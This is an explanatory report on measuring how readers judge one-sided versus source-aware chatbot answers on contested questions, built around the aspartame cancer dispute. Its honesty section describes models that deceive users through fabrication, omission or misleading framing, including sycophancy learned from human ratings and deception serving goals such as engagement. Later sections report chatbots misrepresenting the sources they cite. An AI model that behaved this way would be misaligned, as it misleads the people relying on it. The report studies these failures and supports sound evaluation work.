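# How people judge one-sided and source-aware chatbot answers on contested questions, and what their ratings can show about honesty

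## What is being compared, and what it means to be misled

A contested question is one on which informed people or credible sources disagree about facts, values or both. People now put many such questions to chatbots and AI search tools, which sometimes argue for one side and sometimes explain who claims what and how far each source deserves trust. Researchers can test both kinds of answer by asking readers which they prefer and whether they feel misled, and by checking what they understood. Developers use the ratings to compare models and train new ones, but it is less clear what a good rating shows about an answer's honesty.

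Take a question about aspartame, an artificial sweetener that manufacturers have put in diet drinks, chewing gum and many other products since the 1980s. Someone asks a chatbot whether it causes cancer and gets this reply:

> In July 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, announced that it had classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". Its panel of 25 independent experts found three studies they could use to assess a link with liver cancer. In all three, drinking artificially sweetened beverages was associated with a higher risk of the disease, either overall or in important subgroups. Researchers have also reported more tumours in mice and rats that ate aspartame.

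A different chatbot might reply:

> Two expert bodies reported on aspartame in July 2023, but they were answering different questions. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, asks whether a substance can cause cancer, whatever the dose. It called aspartame "possibly carcinogenic", the third-highest of its four levels. Three studies linked sweetened drinks to liver cancer, but the experts could not rule out chance, bias or other differences between people who drank them and people who did not. JECFA, a joint committee of the WHO and the UN's food agency, asks how likely harm is at the amounts people consume. It found the evidence of a link in humans unconvincing and kept its daily limit of 40 mg per kilogram of body weight. A 70 kg adult would have to drink more than 9 to 14 cans of diet soft drink a day to exceed that. The additive's sponsors gave JECFA unpublished studies, while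 IARC uses only publicly available ones, though the two sets of evidence on aspartame overlapped a great deal. Campaigners object that six of JECFA's 13 members had ties to the International Life Sciences Institute, of which Coca-Cola was a member until 2021. The WHO replies that, to its knowledge, those experts had taken no part in the institute's activities for at least ten years.

Every sentence in both replies is accurate, but someone who reads only the shorter one could easily conclude that a daily can of diet cola carries a known cancer risk, which neither IARC nor JECFA concluded. IARC's classes grade the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer a given dose causes, so two substances in the same class can differ widely in risk. IARC and JECFA's joint press release, *Aspartame hazard and risk assessment results released* (2023), gives the verdicts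 and the calculation about the cans, and their *Summary of findings of the evaluation of aspartame* (2023) gives the two panels' reasoning.

IARC and JECFA also disagree less than their headline verdicts suggest. Both panels saw an association between aspartame and liver cancer, and neither could exclude chance, bias or confounding (some other difference between the groups that accounts for the link). IARC called this evidence "limited" and JECFA called it "not convincing". The panels did disagree about possible mechanisms. IARC's panel saw consistent evidence that aspartame induces oxidative stress in experimental systems, whereas JECFA thought most studies of such mechanisms were too poorly designed to be much use. A minority of IARC's panel wanted the next class up, "probably carcinogenic", because they considered the animal evidence sufficient.

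### One-sided, balanced and source-aware answers

The shorter reply is a one-sided answer, meaning that it gives the case for one position and leaves out relevant evidence or arguments against it, even though every sentence is true. A reply that cited only JECFA's reaffirmed limit and the 9 to 14 cans would also be true but one-sided, in favor of the opposite position.

A balanced answer gives opposing positions similar space without indicating how well each is supported. For aspartame it might run: the WHO's cancer agency considers the sweetener a possible carcinogen, a joint UN committee considers it safe within limits, and experts continue to debate the issue. Nothing in that is false either, but a reader might picture two camps of scientists who disagree about diet cola, when the panels had read largely the same studies and noted much the same weaknesses in them. (Where the evidence for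 two positions is very unequal, this kind of even-handedness becomes false balance.)

The longer reply is a source-aware answer. It reports the disagreement and adds source-credibility context, which is information about who makes a claim, their evidence and interests, and how much expert support the claim has. This context takes the most work to provide because it has to be checked like any other claim.

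The complaint about the six panel members, for instance, comes from *Did a Coca-Cola front group sway a WHO review of aspartame?* by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which concludes from it that the public should not rely on JECFA's findings. All six ties it lists are former ones. On the other side, JECFA's official report, *Evaluation of certain food additives* (2023), states that all the experts had declared their interests and that no conflicts had been identified. But according to an August 2023 Guardian article, reposted as the Consumers' Association of Penang's *Revealed*, the WHO had admitted to the French newspaper Le Parisien that two people then working with the institute had taken part in the process, and it regretted that neither had declared this. The source-aware answer above leaves those two people out, and perhaps it should include them.

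Claims about who funded the science need the same care. A third organisation, the campaign group foodwatch (2025), claims that JECFA's conclusion relied heavily on one industry-funded study from 1981, conducted by the leading manufacturer. This is apparently the study in which Ishii and colleagues fed aspartame to rats for 104 weeks. JECFA does derive its limit from that experiment. The rats showed no adverse effect at the highest dose, 4,000 mg per kilogram per day, and the committee divided that by a safety factor of 100 to get 40 mg. It also relied on the study when it judged the cancer risk, because it thought that Ishii's experiment came close to meeting current standards, although none of the animal experiments would meet them. But JECFA also considered 11 other animal studies and the human data, and a third party had re-examined the Ishii tissue samples and confirmed the lack of carcinogenic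 effects. So "relied heavily" is defensible, but "a single study" is too strong. A chatbot that repeated foodwatch's sentence and named the group would give its reader some context about source credibility, but that context would be rather poor.

Nobody can check every claim on the internet this thoroughly by hand. *Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes tools that would automate the work. "Reliability tracking" software would collect a public figure's past statements, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and score them against primary sources and later events. The estimated cost is between cents and hundreds of dollars per person. "Provenance tracing" would link a claim back through its citations to the original data and adjust for known conflicts of interest. Context notes, modelled on X's Community Notes, would appear as small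 cards beside questionable claims, but only where a large consensus of readers is likely to find them helpful.

Early prototypes exist for some of this, and the technology looks feasible. Controversial subjects are harder. Forethought's best guess is to let users specify which sources they trust, or to mark the subject as controversial, but either choice leaves readers to decide whom to believe. A context note is published because readers are expected to like it, so it is open to the same doubt as any other well-rated text.

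Source-credibility context also has a different use when a dispute concerns values. Whether aspartame causes cancer is a question of fact, even if it is hard to settle, but whether a government should put warnings on cans while the evidence remains limited is a question of values, because it depends on how much caution people want and what they would give up for it. Toxicologists know more than other people about liver tumours, but this gives them no special authority on how cautious a country should be. IARC makes no health recommendations and leaves regulation to governments. A source-aware answer about warnings can still describe who takes which position, what they stand to gain, and whether their factual claims hold up, but it cannot report which side is right in the way it can report how strong the evidence is.

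### Being misled and feeling misled

An answer has misled a reader if it leaves her with a less accurate belief, or with more confidence than the evidence warrants. Researchers usually measure perceived misleadingness instead, which is how far readers say that an answer misled them or could mislead others. Readers may be misled without noticing, or may say an answer misled them when it did not.

Suppose a man reads the one-sided answer, decides that his daily diet cola is dangerous, and rates the answer as clear and fair. The answer has misled him, but he doesn't feel misled. This case is the most worrying because readers often fail to notice what an answer omits. His sister reads the same answer and reaches the same conclusion, but she wonders why it mentions only one agency and tells the researcher that it seemed slanted. The answer has misled her too, and she feels misled, but her correct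 suspicion helps her little because she doesn't know what is missing.

A third reader, who was certain that aspartame causes cancer, gets the source-aware answer. He becomes a little less certain, which is an improvement, but he complains that the answer repeats industry propaganda. He feels misled although the answer has not misled him. A fourth reader gets the same answer and is not misled and does not feel misled. She can explain afterwards why the two verdicts differ, and she thinks the answer treated her fairly.

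Whether an answer misleads therefore depends partly on who reads it. The one-sided answer won't mislead a toxicologist who already knows JECFA's report, but the toxicologist may still say, correctly, that it could mislead others. The word "less" is a further complication. The man with the diet cola may have known nothing about aspartame beforehand, and he has now learned one true thing, IARC's classification, so he is in some respects better informed. His error is being too confident in a conclusion about his own risk, which is why the definition covers unwarranted confidence as well as false belief.

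The definition applies only partly to disputes about values. An answer can give a reader false beliefs about what supporters of warning labels argue, or about how many experts agree with them. But researchers cannot mark the reader's view on how much caution is enough as correct or incorrect.

### Honesty, truthfulness and the routes to a false impression

Honesty is a property of speakers, while truthfulness is a property of statements. An honest speaker asserts what it believes and does not try to give its listener a belief that it takes to be false. A statement is true if it matches the world, regardless of who makes it or why. A doctor who sincerely repeats an outdated finding is therefore honest, even though the finding is untrue. A salesman who makes up a claim is being dishonest, even if the claim happens to be right.

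It is disputed whether chatbots have beliefs or intentions to which the first definition could apply. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, avoid this problem by defining deception through its effects, as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs in its recipients. In their example, a model falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model might lack accurate information and fill the gap with something plausible. It might have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement. Or it might pursue some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve. A reader who rates the answer cannot tell these cases apart, because the text is the same in each. Her rating is therefore at best evidence about the text,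 and only very indirectly about the honesty of whatever produced it.

Shi and colleagues distinguish three ways output can mislead. Fabrication means producing false content, such as a claim that JECFA withdrew its limit in 2023. Omission means leaving out relevant true information, as the one-sided answer on aspartame does. The third, which they call pragmatic distortion, means making technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what they imply in conversation. When people deliberately use true statements to mislead, psychologists call it paltering.

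Distortion by emphasis is easiest to see with numbers. In one experiment that JECFA reviewed, 18.1% of male mice on the highest dose of aspartame developed liver cancer, compared with 5.1% of untreated males. The dose was 4,000 mg per kilogram per day, a hundred times the human limit, and female mice on the same dose showed no increase. The rate among untreated male mice in the same laboratory had ranged from 0 to 26.3% over the years, so 18.1% was not unusual there. JECFA considered the finding to be of uncertain relevance. A writer could include all of these facts and still mislead readers by opening with the alarming fact that the rate more than tripled and leaving the laboratory's usual range to a technical clause near the end.

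Selective facts can also mislead in the manufacturer's favour. The statement that only one laboratory's long-term animal studies found more cancer with aspartame sounds more reassuring if it omits JECFA's judgement that none of the studies on either side would meet current testing standards.

True but selective answers are the hard case because a fact-checker who goes through one line by line will find nothing to correct. A rule against omission is not enough, since every answer omits nearly everything, and somebody has to decide which missing facts would have changed a reasonable reader's conclusion. Automated tests of chatbots mostly don't cover this problem. Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, and found that all 50 test for fabrication but only 18% test for omission. Three touch on pragmatic distortion, and none makes it a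 main subject. They explain that a test of omission must specify what should have been said, and a test of distortion requires a judgement about what recipients would infer.

Forethought has suggested a way to automate part of that judgement, called "pedantic mode". Software would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, including ambiguous ones, and score each against sources. That might catch the hint that diet cola is dangerous. But what ordinary readers infer may well differ from what a careful reader could infer, and the only way to find out is to ask or test them.

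### How often it happens, and why the ratings count

Developers already ask people about chatbot answers on a large scale, but seldom about this. In a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those they rated highly. If raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. The same preference would favour a one-sided answer that takes the user's side, even if it contained no error that a rater could mark down.

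*Search Engines in an AI Era* (Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how common such answers have been. It examined three answer engines, which are tools that retrieve web pages and have a language model write a summary with citations. The team first watched 21 participants, most of them researchers or industry experts, use You Chat, Bing Copilot or Perplexity alongside Google. Some searches were on topics from a debate website, and the team worded each of these to favour one side, as in "Why should zoos exist?" or "Why should zoos not exist?" The team then ran an automated evaluation of the three engines on 303 queries from the study. Between 50 and 80% of the answers to debate questions were one-sided and agreed with the question's slant. Perplexity did worst on several of the measures even though it wrote the longest answers, so the extra length did not add viewpoints.

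These figures describe products from 2024, several model generations ago, and should not be read as current rates. The measure is also open to a fair objection, because someone who types "Why should zoos not exist?" may want only the arguments against zoos, perhaps to prepare for a debate. A one-sided reply then does what they asked. The objection does not apply to someone who asks whether aspartame causes cancer, because that question does not request one side.

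## Choosing the questions and writing the answers to compare

Researchers comparing one-sided with source-aware answers need questions on which informed people disagree, and answers that differ only in the feature they want to study. A larger sample won't correct for a flaw in either.

### Finding contested questions

A factual question qualifies if competent bodies or recent reviews reach different conclusions about it. Aspartame barely qualifies, because IARC and JECFA agreed on so much. For questions of values, opinion polls show where the public is divided. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) picked issues that divide Americans in surveys and took prompts from Reddit with five degrees of slant.

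Claims that fact-checkers have debunked are easy to collect but mostly unsuitable here, because a reply that gave a debunked claim and its refutation equal space would create false balance. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 such claims to four chat assistants, which works well for auditing the assistants' sources.

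The questions should include both factual and value disputes, ideally on the same topic. For example, the factual question "Does aspartame cause cancer?" and the value question "Should cans of diet cola carry a cancer warning?" involve the same substance and agencies. If source-credibility context helps readers with one question but not the other, their prior knowledge of sweeteners is unlikely to be the reason.

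Researchers can find prompts in several places, and they usually give up some control to gain realism. Search logs show what people type, but companies rarely release them, and a three-word query gives little idea of what the person wanted. Forum posts give more detail about the asker's situation. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, drew 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They chose communities where a good answer takes expertise, where companies have an interest in shaping opinion, and where people act on the advice. However, forum users aren't typical of the public, and a chatbot may have been trained on the thread a question came from, including the replies.

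Survey questions are carefully worded and have a known split of opinion, but hardly anyone words a question to a chatbot the way a pollster would. Invented facts give the most control. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested language models on fictional people, buildings and newspapers, so that no model could already know the answer. With human readers, invented facts would also remove prior opinions, but they would remove any reason to care about the answer too. A mixed set of questions is probably the best compromise. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, took 20 questions from each of five existing collections, which cover shopping, research, fact-checking, debate and everyday questions from Quora.

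People also ask the same question in different ways. One person might type "Does aspartame cause cancer?" and another "Why is aspartame still legal if it causes cancer?" Vykopal and colleagues wrote their prompts for two imaginary users, one checking a claim and one who already believed it. The share of low-credibility sources that GPT-4o cited rose from 1.8% for the checker to 2.7% for the believer, though the margins of error overlap, and Perplexity showed no rise. The effect on sources may be small, but readers could still judge an answer differently when it follows a loaded question. To test this, researchers should show the same answers under both wordings, because if a chatbot writes a new reply to each, the text will change along with the question.

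### Why two answers are not enough

If we showed people the two aspartame replies from the start of the previous section and most said the source-aware one was better, we couldn't tell whether the information about sources was the reason. That reply is also longer (213 words against 75), covers two positions instead of one, hedges more, sounds calmer, and leaves the reader less worried about diet cola. Any of these differences could explain the choice.

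Using answers straight from commercial products doesn't solve the problem. In tests by Vykopal and colleagues, replies averaged 124 words from Qwen Chat and 466 from GPT-5, so comparing those two products partly means comparing lengths. Even the one-sided aspartame reply includes some source-credibility context, since it mentions the World Health Organization and a panel of 25 independent experts.

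The remedy is a two-by-two design, in which the researcher varies two things separately: whether the answer gives one position or several, and whether it includes source-credibility context. That makes four versions:

| | Without source-credibility context | With source-credibility context |
|---|---|---|
| **One position** | Aspartame may cause cancer. Three studies have linked artificially sweetened drinks to a higher risk of liver cancer, overall or in important subgroups. In one experiment, 18.1% of male mice on the highest dose developed liver cancer, compared with 5.1% of males that ate none. Manufacturers have used the sweetener since the 1980s. It is in many diet drinks, chewing gums, gelatin desserts, ice creams, yogurts and breakfast cereals. Some toothpastes, cough drops and chewable vitamins contain it too. A can of diet drink may contain 200 or 300 mg. | Aspartame may cause cancer.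 Three studies have linked artificially sweetened drinks to a higher risk of liver cancer, overall or in important subgroups. In one experiment, 18.1% of male mice on the highest dose developed liver cancer, compared with 5.1% of males that ate none. The warning comes from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, which called the human evidence limited. Its panel consisted of 25 experts from 12 countries, who considered only publicly available studies. IARC reported that none of them had a conflict of interest. |
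| **Several positions** | Aspartame may cause cancer. Three studies have linked artificially sweetened drinks to a higher risk of liver cancer, overall or in important subgroups. Yet normal amounts may be harmless. A 70 kg adult would need more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink to exceed the daily limit. Manufacturers have used the sweetener since the 1980s. It is in many diet drinks, chewing gums, gelatin desserts, ice creams, yogurts and breakfast cereals. Some toothpastes, cough drops and chewable vitamins contain it too. A can of diet drink may contain 200 or 300 mg. | Aspartame may cause cancer. Three studies have linked artificially sweetened drinks to a higher risk of liver cancer, overall or in important subgroups. Yet normal amounts may be harmless. A 70 kg adult would need more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink to exceed the daily limit. The warning comes from IARC, the World Health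 Organization's cancer agency, which called the human evidence limited. The limit comes from JECFA, a UN committee on food additives, which called it unconvincing. Both reported no conflicts of interest, though campaigners dispute this for JECFA. |

All four answers have between 88 and 94 words and share their first two sentences. Each then gives one more argument, either for the same position or for the opposing one, so that no answer has an advantage from containing more arguments. The rest is either information about the sources or harmless facts about sweetened products. The shared text should be identical because readers may react to any stray difference. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) matched its texts even more closely in an experiment on language models. In one scenario, the text with a valid statistic and the text with an impossible one differed by two characters.

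Suppose readers rate the fairness of each version from 0 to 100, and the averages (invented here) come out like this:

| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 50 | 62 |
| Several positions | 66 | 68 |

A study with only two answers would find an 18-point advantage for the source-aware answer (68 versus 50). The full design shows that 16 of those points come from adding the second position and only 2 from then adding context. But context adds 12 points to the answer that gives one position. Statisticians call the difference between the two context effects, 2 − 12 = −10, an interaction.

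In this example, the context raises the fairness rating most for the answer that never mentions JECFA's view. IARC's credentials make that answer look fairer, though it is still just as one-sided. This could easily happen with real readers, and a study with only two answers could not detect it.

In this design, the number of positions is still confounded with the conclusion, because both one-position versions suggest that aspartame is dangerous, whereas the others leave the matter more open. Researchers can address this by writing a second pair of one-position answers that argue for aspartame's safety and averaging over the two directions. This also prevents readers' existing views of sweeteners from deciding the result. The harmless facts may introduce another confound, since a long list of everyday products could make a cancer warning more frightening.

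### What to tell readers about a source

Full source-credibility context covers identity, expertise, interests, type of evidence and expert agreement, and the short versions above include only some of this.

Identity and expertise are usually the easiest to check. Jin and colleagues' scoring guide for web pages can serve as a checklist. It covers whether a page has a named author with verifiable credentials, whether its owner and funding are disclosed, and whether the site has an established reputation.

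Interests take more work to describe because a declaration covers only what the rules require. A Guardian report, reposted on Slashdot as *WHO Aspartame Safety Panel Linked To Alleged Coca-Cola Front Group*, quotes a WHO spokesperson as saying that the organisation's guidelines require disclosure only for the last four years. So when JECFA reports no conflicts of interest, an expert could still have worked with an industry body five years earlier. A careful writer would state the period the declaration covers, find out who paid for the underlying studies as well as who sat on the panel, and look for the organisation's reply to any accusation.

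An official label is not enough to show readers what type of evidence supports a claim. IARC's *Aspartame, Methyleugenol, and Isoeugenol* (2024) puts both aspartame and isoeugenol in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic", on different evidence. The evidence for aspartame was limited in humans, in animals and on mechanisms, while for isoeugenol it was inadequate in humans but sufficient in animals. Readers therefore learn more from a description of the studies. According to Scientific American's *Aspartame Declared 'Possible' Carcinogen. Here's What That Really Means*, the three liver cancer studies covered four large groups of people in the United States and ten European countries, and IARC could not rule out that people already at higher risk of cancer were more likely to choose sweetened products.

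Expert agreement is the hardest item to establish, and chatbots often just say something like "most scientists believe". The best evidence is a survey of specialists or a set of independent reviews. Statements from regulators also help if each regulator reached its view independently. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to IARC and JEFCA summary on aspartame*, the chief scientific adviser of the UK's Food Standards Agency welcomed JECFA's report as supporting the agency's view that the sweetener is safe at permitted levels. This shows that another regulator agrees with JECFA, but not what toxicologists in general think.

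Including information about whether agencies agree also causes a problem for the two-by-two design. An answer that mentions experts who disagree with IARC introduces a second position, so it doesn't belong in the one-position row. The four versions therefore leave out this information, except for what the opposing positions reveal. Researchers who want to test its effect can write a fifth version that adds it to the answer with several positions and context.

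### Why the context may be wrong

Recent audits have found many faults in the sources that chatbots cite and in how chatbots use them. That is a reason not to let a chatbot write the context, although it would be much quicker.

Outright disinformation is rare among the sources chatbots cite. Vykopal and colleagues looked up the sites that four assistants cited in the second half of 2025, mostly using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. On average, 71% of GPT-5's rated sources and 86% of Perplexity's were credible, and low-credibility sites made up 0.7 to 2.3%, depending on the assistant. But GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per conversation, and 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. These figures exclude sites that had no rating.

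A credible source also doesn't help if the answer misreports it. Seo and colleagues compared 761,495 citations from ten models with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of cases, the page did not properly support the sentence, usually because it didn't contain the claim. In 27.1%, the source was of an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. No model did well on both counts. GPT-5 cited unsuitable types of source only 8.0% of the time but misreported 42.3% of its sources, whereas Claude Haiku misreported 12.3% and cited unsuitable types 30.1% of the time. Depending on the model, 71.3% to 96.1% of the answers examined contained at least one faulty citation.

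Seo and colleagues relied on a language model, GPT-4o mini, for grading, though it agreed well with human graders on samples of 200. Their measure of suitability is also coarse, because it depends only on the subject and the type of publication. An official body gets the same score on a medical question whatever ties its experts have to industry, and the measure could not distinguish IARC from JECFA on aspartame.

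In SourceBench, Jin and colleagues measured quality more broadly, scoring 3,996 sources from 12 systems on eight criteria, including accuracy, objectivity and ownership. GPT-5 came first with 89 out of 100, and the other systems scored between 78 and 83. The ranking calls for some caution because two graduate students marked only 45 pages to calibrate the automated grader, and one author is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

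Their result on debate questions matters more for this kind of experiment. GPT-5 had the best sources overall but scored only 0.38 on a measure of whether its answers acknowledged a dispute, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.72 with weaker sources. Better sources evidently don't guarantee that a chatbot's answers will mention expert disagreement.

Models can also weigh sources badly when they are given all of them. Schuster and colleagues gave 13 openly available models two conflicting statements about a fictional person or thing, each attributed to a different kind of source. The models generally favoured governments, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. But the order reversed when the researchers repeated the social media user's statement, even though no new source supported it. Repetition shifted the models' preferences by 30 percentage points on average. When two social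 media users backed a statement that appeared only once, the shift was 6 points.

These were forced choices between invented facts, so chatbots may behave differently on real questions. But real claims do get repeated. The accusation about JECFA's panel members appeared on U.S. Right to Know's website, then in the drinks trade publication Just Drinks, in *WHO defends aspartame panel allegedly linked to Coca-Cola affiliated group*, and in newspaper coverage that other sites reposted. A chatbot that counted these pages as independent confirmation would badly mislead its readers about the evidence.

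Pradhan and Goley tested whether models notice bad statistics. They built workplace chats in which four people gave conflicting estimates, and measured how far a model moved towards one of them:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (that person's estimate − average of the others)

An influence of 0 means the model followed the others, and an influence of 1 means it followed the person in question. In one chat, the others estimated customer retention at about 82%, while an analyst put it at 49% with an impossibly narrow margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted in its reasoning that the margin looked suspicious, then settled on 52 to 55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91. Across six models, adding impossible statistics to a plausible method gave the lone dissenter about 74% as much extra influence as adding valid statistics did.

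The models could often spot such errors when they were shown a claim on its own. All six identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time, but none caught a subtler error in a marketing study more than 23% of the time. Instructions to check the numbers also reduced most models' reliance on valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but the term is slightly too strong for Claude Opus 4.5. After a general instruction to check the statistics, the influence of impossible figures on that model fell by 0.24, while the influence of valid ones fell by only 0.05. Still, nobody could rely on such a prompt to produce trustworthy context.

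Other attempts to make models judge their sources have achieved little so far. *ConflictScore* (2026) introduces a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, and the measure treats every document as equally reliable. Asking a model to assess the documents' trustworthiness first raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, only from 85.03 to 85.19.

A chatbot can still draft the answers for an experiment, but a person has to check each statement about a source against the original document. Otherwise the study may test how readers respond to false context. That is worth studying too, but only if the researchers know the context is false.

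### Checks before launch

Before participants see the answers, independent experts should confirm that each version matches its label. They should read the versions in random order, without being told which is which. For each one, they should record how many positions it presents, what it reveals about the sources, what a typical reader would conclude, and whether anything is inaccurate. If an expert finds two positions in an answer that should have one, the researcher has to rewrite it. For the one-sided versions, the experts should also name the most important missing fact, which researchers will need later to decide whether a reader has been misled.

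A study needs more than one expert, because even specialists disagree about what counts as a credible source. Seo and colleagues had ten specialists in each field rate which types of publication suit that field's questions. To check their automated judge, they had three people grade each sample. A reader study with a few dozen answers could use fewer experts, as long as they rate the answers separately and the researchers report how often the experts agreed.

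A small group of ordinary readers should then rate the answers' tone, confidence and clarity, because experts are poor judges of how alarming a sentence sounds to someone who has never heard of IARC. If these readers find the versions with context colder or more hesitant, the researcher can adjust the wording, or at least report the difference.

Length and reading difficulty are easier to match. A common measure of difficulty, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, estimates the years of American schooling a reader needs:

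grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The four aspartame versions average between 11.8 and 14.7 words per sentence. That difference alone changes the reading level by about 1.1 grades, and splitting one sentence in the one-position answer with context would remove about half of it. But the readability formula counts only words, sentences and syllables, so it cannot show whether readers understand the difference between "can cause cancer" and "is likely to cause cancer at this dose", which both use short, familiar words.

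## Asking which answer people approve of or prefer

Researchers can measure whether people like an answer in two ways. They can show each reader one answer and ask how much the reader approves of it, or show each reader two answers to the same question and ask which one the reader prefers. An answer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### One answer or two

Rating one answer is closer to real use than choosing between two. Someone who asks a chatbot about aspartame gets a single reply, with no other answer to show what it left out. Ratings also measure how much people like each answer, so they can show that people disliked both.

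The weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. Suppose a strict reader would give the one-sided aspartame answer 0.4 out of 1 and the source-aware answer 0.5, while a generous reader would give them 0.8 and 0.9. If the strict reader sees only the source-aware answer and the generous reader sees only the one-sided answer, the one-sided answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.5, even though both readers would rate the source-aware answer slightly better. These chance differences average out only in a large sample.

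If asked to choose, both of these people would pick the source-aware answer, however strict they are. Asking for a choice is therefore more sensitive than asking for approval, given the same number of readers. But comparing the answers also shows readers what each one leaves out. Anyone who sees the two aspartame replies side by side learns that JECFA kept its daily limit and that the shorter reply didn't mention it, so her choice is an informed one. If she had seen only the shorter reply at home, she might have approved of it as much as she would of the longer one.

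Choices also don't show how strongly people feel. Imagine 100 readers, of whom 60 would rate a one-sided answer 0.75 and a balanced one 0.70. The other 40 hold the opposite view and would rate them 0.25 and 0.70. The balanced answer has a higher average rating, 0.70 compared with 0.55, but 60 of the 100 readers would choose the one-sided answer.

A researcher can collect both measures from the same people by having each reader rate one answer, then showing them the other and asking which they prefer. Half the readers should start with each version. Only the rating resembles real use, because readers have seen both answers by the time they choose.

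### Approval from people who disagree

Stray and colleagues used ratings of single answers in their study, whose Reddit prompts the previous section mentioned. Their dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people in the United States. It covers 20 issues on which Americans disagree mainly about values, including abortion, gun control, school vouchers and the death penalty. The team took ten questions on each issue and generated eight answers to each question, for a total of 1,600 answers.

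Five of the eight answers were defaults from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, which were given little instruction beyond a length of 150 words. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and one balanced. For the balanced answer, it cut the two one-sided answers down to short paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing sentence or two about trade-offs, without taking a side. Each side's argument came first half the time.

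Every participant got four issues at random. For each issue, they first gave their own position by choosing between two options, such as whether abortion should be legal or illegal in all or most cases. Then they read one question and one answer, without knowing which model had written it, and rated how much they agreed with seven statements. Five were about the answer: it summarised the issue well, they approved of it, it was biased against their view, it was fair, and it included their view. The other two were that they could trust the chatbot and that they would use it again.

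A participant's side therefore depended on the issue. A Republican who opposed the death penalty counted as on the liberal side of that issue. This was sensible because most participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others.

The team converted agreement with "I approve of this AI response" to a scale on which "strongly disagree" is 0, "neither agree nor disagree" is 0.5, "agree" is 0.75 and "strongly agree" is 1. The averages over all 20 issues were:

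| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| One-sided, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

People who agreed with a one-sided answer rated it about 0.75, and people who disagreed rated it a little under 0.5. Both sides rated the balanced answer nearly 0.7, which was about 0.06 lower than the one-sided answer's rating among people who agreed with it and about 0.21 higher than its rating among people who disagreed. On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

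Some issues were large exceptions to the averages. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one on their own side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14% lower for the balanced answer. The balanced answers on these issues had the same structure as those on other issues, and Stray and colleagues think readers objected to seeing the other side included at all.

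Approval also depended on the question's wording. Answers to charged questions, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?", scored significantly lower than answers to neutral ones, especially among default answers. The models wrote a new answer to each question, so differences in the answers may also have contributed.

A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the study never tested a source-aware answer. The balanced answers gave no context about source credibility, and the way the team made them practically ruled it out. The team instructed the model to state arguments in the one-sided texts directly as facts, rather than attribute them to supporters, and the balanced answers were condensed versions of those texts. In the two-by-two design, PARETO therefore compares one position with several, without source context in either case. The one-sided answers also had a more assertive tone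 and lacked the closing remarks about trade-offs, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of positions.

### What readers meant by "fair"

The most important result for questionnaire design is that average agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower among people who read a balanced answer than among people who read an answer arguing for their own side.

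This result does suggest that a chatbot loses very little by being balanced, which Stray and colleagues present as good news. But it also means that readers who agreed with a one-sided answer found it about as fair as one that gave both sides. Their fairness ratings hardly reflected that the one-sided answer, by design, made no case for the opposing view. A researcher who gave the one-sided aspartame answer only to people already worried about sweeteners might get an excellent fairness score and conclude that there was nothing wrong with the answer.

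Readers on the opposing side did notice the slant. On all seven statements, one-sided answers did best with readers on the side they argued for. A fairness question can therefore help detect a slanted answer if enough of the people answering it disagree with the slant.

Asking more questions of this kind helps less than we might expect, because people who approved of an answer also tended to call it fair, say it included their view, and deny that it was biased against them. The bias statement correlated least with the rest, perhaps because it was the only one where agreement counted against the answer, which makes it easier to misread. The two statements about trusting and reusing the chatbot followed the same pattern.

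Stray and colleagues conclude that all these statements measure a single underlying attitude. Earlier research on news similarly found that readers' judgements of accuracy, honesty, fairness, balance and completeness rise and fall together, even though they are different in principle. High scores on all seven statements are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than seven. If we added "This answer is honest" to the list, its ratings would probably rise and fall with the others.

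The correlation between approval and fairness is compatible with the finding that approval fell by about 0.06 while fairness hardly fell at all. People who give higher approval ratings also tend to give higher fairness ratings, but a change in the answer can still move one average more than the other. Asking about approval and fairness separately is still useful, as long as nobody counts the results as independent confirmation.

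### What people wrote

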